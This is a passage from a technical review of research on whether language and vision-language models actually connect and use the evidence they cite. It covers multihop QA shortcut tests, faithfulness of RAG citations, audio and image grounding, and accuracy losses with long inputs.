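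Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, showed that a model can score well on both its answer and its supporting facts without connecting those facts, which they call disconnected reasoning. In their example, a question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. A sound reader takes the year from the first passage and uses it to find the second. But because only one passage mentions the Cold War and only one gives a country's year of independence, a model can find each passage from a phrase in the question, answer "India" and list both supporting facts without comparing the years.

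They test for it by hiding part of the evidence. Let $C$ be the whole context, $F_s$ the set of supporting facts and $M(Q,C)$ the model's output for the question $Q$. The reasoning counts as disconnected if there is some way to divide $F_s$ into two non-empty groups, $F_{s1}$ and $F_{s2}$, so that

$$M(Q,\,C\setminus F_{s1})\;\oplus\;M(Q,\,C\setminus F_{s2})=\text{the correct output}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for a combination too simple to involve any reasoning. Combining answers means keeping the one the model was more confident in, and combining supporting facts means merging the two lists. In the Cold War example, the model sees the India passage in one run and the Cold War passage in the other. If the more confident answer is still "India", the model reached it without seeing both facts in the same run.

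XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 out of 100 on HotpotQA. The test could reproduce all but 17.5 of those points from the separate halves, and a much simpler recurrent network had already gained roughly that many by connecting facts. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the older network by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts. So most of the apparent progress in multi-step reasoning came from getting better at finding each piece separately.

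These numbers are now dated, and even for XLNet they should be read with some care. The test shows that a model *could* have reached its answer without connecting the facts, but not that it did so when it had both. It also counts lucky guesses as disconnected reasoning. In the birth-date question, a model shown only Anna's date might guess "Anna" with 60% confidence, and one shown only Carl's might guess "Carl" with 55%. The test takes the more confident guess, "Anna", which happens to be right. With pure guessing, the chosen answer would be right on about half of such questions.

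Naming the supporting facts required even less connection between them than answering the question did. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the split contexts, it identified supporting paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.2 and supporting sentences with an F1 of up to 75.7. These are upper estimates, because the model was trained to do as well as possible without connecting the facts.

F1 scores for identifying sources include partial credit. A model that names both correct paragraphs and one wrong one has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8, but its exact-match score is zero. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) reports both scores for a BERT model that identified supporting paragraphs.

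| Score | Full context | Split contexts |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94.1 | 73.9 |
| Exact match | 86.1 | 17.3 |

The model could rarely assemble the right list from the two halves when scored by exact match. But this score is probably too harsh, because a model that has learned to name two supporting paragraphs will tend to name a substitute when one is missing, which makes the merged list wrong. The true figure for BERT is likely between the two rows.

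For the birth-date question, a perfect list of supporting facts would be even weaker evidence that the model connected them, because the question names both people and a model can look up each one separately.

### Withholding a fact

A model that never connects two facts won't notice when one of them is missing. Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a second test, in which a model must also say whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. (This is a property of the context, whereas ERASER's sufficiency is a property of a rationale.)

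The test uses three versions of each question with two supporting facts. Two versions each lack one of the facts. The third has both but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so all three have the same number of paragraphs. The model gets credit only if it correctly judges whether the context is sufficient in all three. If the passage about the start of the Cold War is missing, a disconnected model picks the next best match, a passage about a war that began in 1950. It judges the context sufficient because it doesn't check whether 1950 matches the year of India's independence.

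This made the dataset harder to solve with disconnected reasoning, but not impossible. The answer F1 that XLNet could reach without connecting facts fell from 59.8 to 40.7. Some of the remaining score may come from checking for each fact separately. For example, a model could check whether there is a date for Anna and whether there is one for Carl, and correctly judge every version of the birth-date question without comparing the two dates. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover how a model combines the facts.

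They also warn that the first test can misjudge models that have already memorized some of the facts. A model that has memorized when the Cold War started can connect that year to the India passage and answer correctly given only that passage. The test would count this as disconnected reasoning, although the model connected the facts properly. They argue that the sufficiency test reduces the problem because a model that connects facts still has an advantage in judging whether the context is complete.

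This caveat mattered less for XLNet than it does for current language models, which have memorized much of Wikipedia. *NeoQA* (2025) illustrates it with a HotpotQA question about how far the parish of a house called Shenley Hall is from central London. Answering requires two facts, the village and its distance from London. If a model answers correctly when given only the distance, it may have memorized the village or guessed from the wording. *NeoQA* removes the ambiguity with questions about invented news events, which no model can have memorized. The models it tested had difficulty distinguishing sufficient from insufficient evidence and often relied on shortcuts.

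*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) applies the same idea to language puzzles. It deletes one example from a solvable puzzle to make an otherwise identical unsolvable one. Its review of earlier tests finds that language models often answer confidently when the evidence is inadequate. But *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) cites work by Joren and colleagues in which language models could, in many cases, directly judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

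### Do current language models connect facts?

Models can connect the facts they use, but not reliably enough for a correct answer to show that they did. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found evidence of such a connection in Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, using puzzles that linked two facts through a concept the prompt never mentioned. After 20 examples, the model was highly accurate, and its internal states suggested that it first worked out the linking concept and then used it to find the answer.

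In other cases, a model retrieves the right facts but doesn't connect them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research on the "compositionality gap", in which a model answers two simple questions correctly but fails the question that combines them. Studies of models' internals found that models often retrieve the linking fact but don't use it in later layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, also describes models that store a direct link between the first and last items in a chain, so they can give the right answer without using the items in between.

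Most of the models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) failed a very simple version of the problem. Each test item had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. To find Dora's birth year, for example, a model might have to combine the statement that Dora was born in the same year as Anna with Anna's birth year. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of other text accompanied the facts. These research models had only general pretraining, so the result is better evidence of how hard this skill is to learn from ordinary text than of how well finished products perform.

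Larger commercial models do better, though some of their success comes from memory and shortcuts. In an example from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a language model had to name the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace. It had only one paragraph, about a city in Hancock County, and it correctly answered "Hancock County". But when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. The model had apparently matched the word "county" without working out where Dismore was born.

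To prevent this, Yun and colleagues took existing questions, rewrote the supporting passages around invented names, and added false trails that branch off from the correct chain at different steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.1% with the original passages to 50.9% with the invented names, and to 47.7% when the false trails were added. (The last score is 44.3% in their main comparison.) The model scored zero without any passages, which confirms that it couldn't have remembered the answers. A language model wrote the new passages, so errors in them may account for part of the drop. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

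A model can get a multi-step question wrong because it overlooked one of the facts or because it failed to connect them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate the two by telling models which two of 18 documents contained the answer. When both documents were near the end of the context, this raised accuracy on one dataset by 4.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers had therefore come from failing to find the evidence. The hint may also have made the facts easier to combine by leaving the model fewer documents to consider, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit on how much of the problem was finding the documents.

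They also tested Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, a model that can write out its reasoning before answering. With that option on, it did as well among distracting documents as models that had only the two relevant ones. Written reasoning still doesn't remove every difficulty. *Omanic* (2026), a set of 967 four-step questions with an answer for every step, finds that errors carry forward and that later steps go wrong more often. The step-by-step answers show where the reasoning went wrong, which a list of supporting facts cannot do.

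### Correct citations and faithful ones

Many AI systems search for documents, give them to a language model and ask it to cite them in its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. People usually check such a citation by reading the source to see whether it supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this check covers only part of what a citation implies. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

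1. The cited document was among those the model received.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation that meets the second condition is correct. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model could almost certainly have answered without the document. If it answered from memory and then searched for a document that supported the answer, it did what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The citation is then unfaithful, even though the answer and citation look the same as if the model had used the document.

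Post-rationalization can also produce incorrect citations. In the same example, a second document says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that searches the documents for its answer word might cite this one, although it doesn't say that Berlin is the capital. Careful readers would catch that mistake, but they couldn't tell from the text alone whether a correct citation was faithful.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting sources. Their citations are unfaithful by design, because a source found later can't have influenced the statement. Faithfulness is harder to judge when a model writes statements and citations together, as in the experiments below.

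### Planting words in another passage

If a citation shows where a statement came from, adding a few words to an irrelevant passage shouldn't move it. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to cite sources:

1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, usually only two to four tokens long, to the end of a different document.
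3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered document for the same phrase.

The phrase might be "Emperor penguin", which provides no evidence about penguins by itself. The model still cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen the document at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else. The paper's headline figure, "up to 57%", is the highest of these three rates.

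Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

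When Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three datasets that use Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth that uses other web pages. The model also wrote longer answers on the fourth dataset, so it is unclear which difference explains the lower rate.

### What the control changed

Altering a context can change a model's citations for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control, the same context without the planting:

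$$\text{effect of planting}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original context exactly, and because the model always picks its most likely next token, it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The 14.0% and the other three figures therefore need no correction. For passages taken from a different question, the control had to come from new runs without planted words, in which models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

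The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without planting, the rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the answer already cited. Planting therefore made the model slightly less likely to cite them, so the 79% to 90% isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied, the effect was 11% to 20%, although only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also set out to count only citations for the same statement, so this problem doesn't necessarily affect their 55%.

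Khan and Bhuyan also dropped a filter from the original test. Wallat and colleagues could match the old statement in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and they calculated the rate from those. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they planted nothing, because the model tended to write the same sentence again. Since the reappearance of the words doesn't show that planting had an effect, they counted every claim.

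### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

The post-rationalization figures of 57% and 14% both come from planting words in relevant but uncited passages. The control is zero for that set-up, so it did not reduce the figure from 57% to 14%.

The filter explains some of the gap. If Wallat and colleagues had counted all the answers, and none of the unmatched ones had cited the altered document for the statement, the 57% would have fallen to roughly 36% to 40%. The models also differ in size and training, but their citation rules may matter more. Command R+ can attach several sources to a single phrase, so it can add the altered document and keep the original one. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite another. Adding a citation is a smaller change than replacing one, and probably easier to provoke.

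The two studies agree much more closely when the words go into a random passage. On questions from the same source, Natural Questions, the rate was 12% in the original and 10.8% in the reproduction. Neither headline figure is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

### Rewarding correct answers

Some newer models learn to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the correct answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all trained from the same Qwen2.5 model, to see whether this training also made their citations more faithful. The table shows the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the planted passage.

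| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the original model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. One would expect this from the rewards, since an agent that answers correctly loses no reward for citing the wrong passage.

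The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. An agent could have cut the rate on Natural Questions from 14% to 10%, a useful improvement, without the experiment reliably detecting it. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they do. The agents had other kinds of extra training too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

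### What a moved citation proves

When planting matching words moves a citation, the model's choice of source evidently depends on those words, which is a good reason to distrust the citation as a record of where the answer came from. In the Ledger case, the model can't have learned who played the Joker from the plot summary, since it gave the same answer before anyone altered the summary.

But the test shows little about where the original answer came from. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then used word matching to choose a citation. In that case, the original citation named the true source, even though the model chose it by an unreliable method. Or the model may have remembered the answer and ignored the article. The citation would move in both cases. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the model may just have been following instructions. They had told it to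 answer from the passages, and after the planting, the plot summary did contain the words of its answer.

If a citation stays the same after "Berlin" is planted in another document, that is also weak evidence that the model used the document it cites. A model could recall that Berlin is the capital, then compare the documents carefully and cite the one that best supports the statement. The planted word wouldn't change its citation, but the citation would still be post-rationalized.

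### Changing the fact itself

A more direct test of the third condition, causal effect, is to change the fact in the documents and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. The model had used the passages if it reported the false value, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

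In one example, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. In another, it followed the altered text and answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd.

Across six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. In an earlier version of the experiment, the rate of claims from memory was about twice as high because Abbas and colleagues had changed the text of each passage but mistakenly left its title unchanged, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics".

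Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support each claim. It was no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary citations well, but not their own experiment, where the edit had removed the correct value from every passage. A careful checker should have flagged a claim that gave 1977 when the passage gave 1952, so the result also shows a weakness in the checkers.

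The size of an edit can affect whether a model relies on the edited passage or on its memory. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, one model answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. Ignoring a passage that contains an impossible date is good judgement, and it doesn't show that the model would ignore an accurate passage.

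The opposite error is possible too. In 220 cases, the same model could produce the correct value without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. This shows that the passages can override its memory, but not whether the model relied on the passages or its memory when the two agreed, as they usually do in normal use. If either would have been enough to produce the answer, as with the OR rule, it may be unclear which one caused it.

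### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal components that make Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal states from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision.

The model's decision to cite the document depended largely on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the model's early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that had already appeared in the document. Copying this one internal state between runs could be enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the most important, although we would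 expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there.

van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while leaving the answers almost untouched. Making the relevant components' output 20% stronger restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly omitted, with a negligible effect on whether it answered correctly. They conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a partly separate process. This would explain why planting a few words can move a citation but leave the answer the same.

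The two processes are probably not fully separate, however. On HotpotQA, the same adjustment raised the share of questions for which the model cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, and correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't measure how much the two processes overlap.

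## Why do models find the right evidence and still answer wrongly?

Models can find the right evidence and still answer wrongly because they misread it, use a neighbouring item instead, or rely more on associations from their training. Long inputs can also prevent a model from using evidence that it can repeat word for word. Studies of sound, images and long text have found each of these problems, but their methods often can't show which one caused a particular error. Some wrong answers that look like bad reasoning are partly failures to attend to the evidence.

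### Detecting a sound and misjudging it

*TRACE* tests this directly, because the exact timing of every relevant sound is known. It combines isolated recordings, such as a dog barking and a door slamming, into 1,000 ten-second scenes. It asks four yes-or-no questions about each scene, one each about the order of sounds, how often a sound occurred, a sound that was present, and a plausible sound that was absent. It also includes 3,000 altered scenes with one question each.

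To score the evidence, they divided each recording into 20 half-second windows, silenced different combinations of windows and estimated Shapley values for the model's preference between "yes" and "no". The target is the part of the recording that contains the sounds needed to answer. They counted an answer as grounded if the target received more attribution per second than the clip as a whole:

$$D_T=\frac{A_T}{|G_T|/T}>1$$

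Here $A_T$ is the target's share of the total attribution, $|G_T|$ is the target's length and $T$ is the length of the clip. If a bark and a slam together last two seconds in a ten-second clip, they take up 20% of it, so they need more than 20% of the attribution.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered scenes and how often its answers were grounded, both as percentages. Questions about absent sounds have no target, so they count only towards accuracy.

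| Model | Accuracy | All answers that were grounded | Wrong answers that were grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4 | 72.4 | 72.5 |

The target's average share of attribution was also similar across models, between 0.259 and 0.306, although their accuracy differed by more than 23 points. The best model's higher accuracy evidently did not come from finding the evidence more often. Its wrong answers were grounded just as often as its answers overall.

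Grounding separated right from wrong answers best in Audio Flamingo 3, but even there it was a weak signal. In that model, 71.6% of all answers and 66.6% of wrong answers were grounded. If 60% of its answers were right, then about 75% of the right ones were grounded, and learning that an answer is grounded would raise the probability that it is right from 60% to only about 63%.

The threshold for grounding is lenient, however. A target that takes up 20% of a clip passes with 21% of the attribution, and attribution scattered at random would pass roughly half the time. The estimates are also noisy, because each uses fewer than five complete passes through the windows. As *TRACE* points out, this noise pulls the grounded and ungrounded shares closer together, so the true share of wrong answers that rest on the target may be higher. But the noise would also hide part of any difference in grounding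 between right and wrong answers, so grounding might matter more than the table suggests.

Within each model, right answers were more likely when the target had a larger share of the attribution, with a 0.1 increase multiplying the odds by 1.06 to 1.34 across models. For a model that is right 60% of the time, even the largest of these effects would raise accuracy only to about 67%. In another result, however, Audio Flamingo Next and Qwen3-Omni put more attribution on the target when they were wrong (0.367 compared with 0.307 for Audio Flamingo Next). The odds come from an analysis that adjusts for differences between scenes, which may explain part of this conflict.

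### Which way the evidence pushes

The sign of the attribution says more about what went wrong. A positive score means that a sound pushed the model towards "yes", and a negative score means that it pushed the model towards "no". *TRACE* reports the target's net score for questions about order:

| Correct answer | Net score when the model was right | Net score when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
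| Yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| No | −0.051 | +0.112 |

When the models answered wrongly, the relevant sounds had, on average, pushed them away from the correct answer. The models had detected the sounds but misjudged their order.

Errors about whether a sound was present had a different pattern. The net score of the target stayed positive even when the model wrongly answered "no", though it fell from +0.420 to +0.098. The sound still pushed the model towards the right answer, but too weakly to overcome a general tendency to say "no". Most of the models had this tendency, and on average they answered correctly for about 81% of absent sounds but only about 64% of present ones. A heat map that shows only the size of each score would make the two kinds of error look alike, although the model misreads the evidence in one and gives it too little weight in the other.

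Counting questions did not show this pattern. The answer "exactly three times" depends on the whole set of barks, so no single bark should push a model towards it. Scoring windows separately is therefore a poor way to find out how a model counts.

When an alteration to a scene changed the correct answer, the models changed their own answers in only 22.8% to 45.9% of cases. Random yes-or-no guessing would change the answer about half the time. The models' tendency to answer "no" probably explains some of the shortfall, since it can keep their answers the same when the scene changes.

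The models also changed their answers in 9.3% to 20.1% of cases where the correct answer stayed the same, for instance after a change in background noise. In these cases, the target's share of attribution moved by about 0.1 on average. *TRACE* treats this as a small shift and concludes that the answers are only weakly related to the evidence. But 0.1 is about a third of the target's average share, so the evidence maps were not especially stable either.

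### Attending to the right part of an image

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found a similar pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared how much attention each layer gave to the areas inside and outside boxes that people had drawn around the evidence. Deeper layers attended more to the boxed areas, whether the answer was right or wrong. In three examples of errors, the models attended to the right area but refused to answer, gave only part of the answer or named something that was not in the picture.

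Since attention weights alone can't establish what a model used, Liu and colleagues also tried an intervention. They used 100 labelled examples to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the human boxes. They then averaged the attention of those layers into a map, smoothed it and darkened the rest of the picture:

$$\text{new brightness}=(0.5+0.5\,e)\times\text{old brightness}$$

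Here $e$ is a pixel's score on the map. A pixel with a score of 1 keeps its brightness, and one with a score of 0 loses half of it.

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on four datasets, which mostly involve reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. Darkening raised exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, by an average of 5.67 points, with gains of 3.6 to 11.1 points for individual models. They conclude that the models had the evidence but underused it.

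### Unused evidence or incomplete perception?

Another plausible explanation for the gain from darkening is that the models had located the evidence without reading it properly. The darkened picture goes through the whole model again, including the part that turns pixels into vectors. If that part had blended the total on a receipt with the numbers around it, darkening those numbers could make the total easier to read. The original attention map would then show that the model had found the total, but not that it had read it correctly.

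A test with noisy pictures is inconclusive. On photographs containing text, highlighting raised the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model's exact-match score by about 27 points on clean pictures and by 16.4 points after Liu and colleagues added heavy noise. The gain on noisy pictures was smaller in points but larger relative to the score without highlighting, which the noise had greatly reduced.

Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so the researchers gave all four models from these two families highlights based on the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. The gains of these four models therefore can't show that they had failed to use evidence they had found themselves.

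The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average, almost the same as the models that used borrowed highlights, so the borrowed highlights don't explain the overall result.

A more serious complication is that, with the darkened pictures, the researchers told the models to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction could raise exact match by itself, because the score rewards copying the exact wording. The researchers also tested a prompt on the original pictures that asked the models to focus on the most relevant evidence, and it made almost no difference. But that prompt didn't tell the models to use only words from the picture, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from that instruction.

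Even if the whole gain came from evidence the models had read but not used, most errors would still need another explanation. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters improved from 73.4% to 78.4%, which removed less than a fifth of its errors.

### Writing down the right values and using others

When a model writes out its reasoning, there is better evidence that it has read something, because the values appear in the text. *MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which a model wrote down the values it needed from a chart or diagram and then used different ones.

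One question asked whether the sum of the two smallest blue values on a line chart was greater than the smallest green value. In its reasoning, the model listed the numbers it needed, 22, 25 and 39, but then chose 22 and 28 as the smallest blue values and 55 as the smallest green one. It correctly calculated that 22 + 28 is less than 55, so it answered "No". It should have compared 22 + 25 with 39, which gives "Yes".

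In another case, a diagram of three overlapping circles showed causes shared by different groups. The model listed "Lack of control" in all three overlaps but compared only the other causes, and it concluded that the groups had no cause in common.

These examples are hand-picked, and Tong and colleagues don't report how often such errors occur. But they also measured attention on 600 questions, using a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. At every layer they measured, the final answer attended more to written evidence that pointed to a wrong answer than to evidence that supported the right one.

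This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models attend to the right evidence even when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues measured attention to regions of a picture, while Tong and colleagues measured attention to individual pieces of evidence in the model's own text. A box drawn around the whole line chart would contain 55 as well as 39, so a model that relied on 55 would match the box perfectly but the individual numbers poorly. Whether an error counts as missing the evidence or misusing it therefore depends partly on how precisely people mark the evidence.

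Tong and colleagues also replaced the pictures with text, either a caption or the computer code that had drawn the chart. Accuracy rose by 10.2 to 23.6 percentage points, and the models attended more to the correct evidence when answering. They argue that the models mainly struggled to select among things they had already perceived. The written-out values support this, but a chart's code gives exact numbers with their labels, so it would prevent misreadings too. The gain is better explained by easier reading and easier selection together.

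### Repeating the evidence but failing to use it

When the input is text, researchers can check whether a model can find the evidence by asking the model to repeat it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence at the start of an input, the question at the end and up to about 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and adding three variables from a list of 50. In separate runs, they asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question exactly.

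With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters copied the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller but still substantial. In one example, the evidence was $x_1=100$, $x_2=x_1$ and $x_3=x_2+46$, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it didn't have the value of $x_2$ and could not find $x_3$.

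Finally, they blocked the models from attending to the filler. The models could now attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the position numbers of the evidence and the question were still far apart. The table shows accuracy (%) without filler and with 30,000 blocked filler tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, blocked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, blocked filler |
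|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Distraction can't explain these losses, because the filler could not influence the answer. Du and colleagues connect the losses with earlier research that attributes such problems to models encountering some positions more often than others in training. A model may therefore be less able to combine two pieces of text separated by an unfamiliar distance, even if it can attend to both.

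Distance between the evidence and the question may not be the only problem. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the evidence came directly before the question and the spaces came before both. But the models could attend to the spaces, so this test separates the effect of length from that of distraction less cleanly.

The copying test shows that a model can repeat a passage on request, but not that it finds the passage when solving a problem. An experiment by Du and colleagues partly answers this objection. They asked Mistral to recite the relevant evidence from a long input, then gave it only the recitation and the question in a new, short prompt. When the original input contained about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% Mistral reached with no filler. Since the model had extracted the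 evidence itself, the long input must have been preventing it from using information it could retrieve.

The effect varied widely between models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in school mathematics and 1.0 in multiple choice, while Gemini gained 6.2 points in mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points in multiple choice, a drop so unlike the other results that something besides length may have contributed. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on these commercial models, so they showed near-perfect retrieval only for Llama and Mistral.

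All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current systems. Written reasoning may reduce the losses, as it helped Qwen3 handle distracting documents in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Those tests used different inputs from those of Du and colleagues, so they don't show that length itself has stopped having an effect.

### Failures to attend

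Attention to the right place sometimes predicts a right answer. In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models on visual puzzles such as rotating a shape or predicting how folded paper will look once unfolded. People solved about 80% of the puzzles, while the best models solved fewer than half.

Across 200 puzzles, the model tended to answer correctly more often when the correct option received more attention while it wrote its reasoning. The correlation was modest, at 0.34, and accounts for about 12% of the variation.

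| Model's answer | Attention to the correct option | Attention to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.24 | 0.16 (average of the wrong options) |
| Wrong | 0.17 | 0.18 (the wrong option it chose) |

When a model answers correctly, the extra attention to the chosen option seems to reflect more than the choice itself. If the model simply attended to whichever option it had already chosen, that option would also have stood out in the wrong answers, but it received almost the same attention as the correct one.

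Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models can identify where to look but can't reason reliably about what is there. But when the models answered wrongly, they gave the correct option no special attention, which suggests that they hadn't identified where to look. In a smaller sample, less than a fifth of the attention fell on the objects that the reasoning mentioned.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, Sinha and colleagues measured attention only in the final layer, and Liu and colleagues found that a method based on the final layer located evidence less accurately than their selected layers did in all six models they compared. The puzzle-solving model may have located the right option in a layer that nobody measured. Second, the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation, which would normally make the model more accurate when the correct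 option got the most attention. The model was right on 35.7% of those puzzles, which made up a quarter of the sample, but on 43.5% of the whole sample.

Another result in *Mind's Eye* suggests that models would make some errors no matter where they attended. People's accuracy fell from above 80% on easy puzzles to about 25% on hard ones, while the models' accuracy stayed between 20% and 45% at every level. If the models could perform the required operation and only slipped sometimes, they should have done better on the easy puzzles. A model that can't work out how paper folds will fail even if it attends to every crease. The study mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be able to perform these operations.

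### Attention that fades during reasoning

A model may also attend to the evidence less and less as it writes. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) studied three small vision-language models that write out their reasoning. They marked the evidence in 900 problems by hand and measured attention at seven points in each response. Between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer, attention to the marked regions fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with a largest fall of 90.8%.

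Some of this decline occurs because attention weights add up to 1 and the image shares them with a growing amount of text. If an image takes up 1,000 positions, the text takes up 100, and every position gets the same weight, the image receives 91% of the attention. After the model writes another 2,900 tokens, the image receives 25%, even though all positions still have equal weight. In two of the three models, the attention that remained on the image became more concentrated on the marked evidence.

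The effect of this decline on accuracy depends on the task. In MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about diagrams and other images, Raghu and Pandev found that confident answers with low visual attention were not clearly less accurate. A model that has written down the lengths of a triangle's sides can finish the calculation from that text. In MMMU-Pro, which contains expert-level science and engineering questions, confident answers with low visual attention were associated with more errors in two of the three models.

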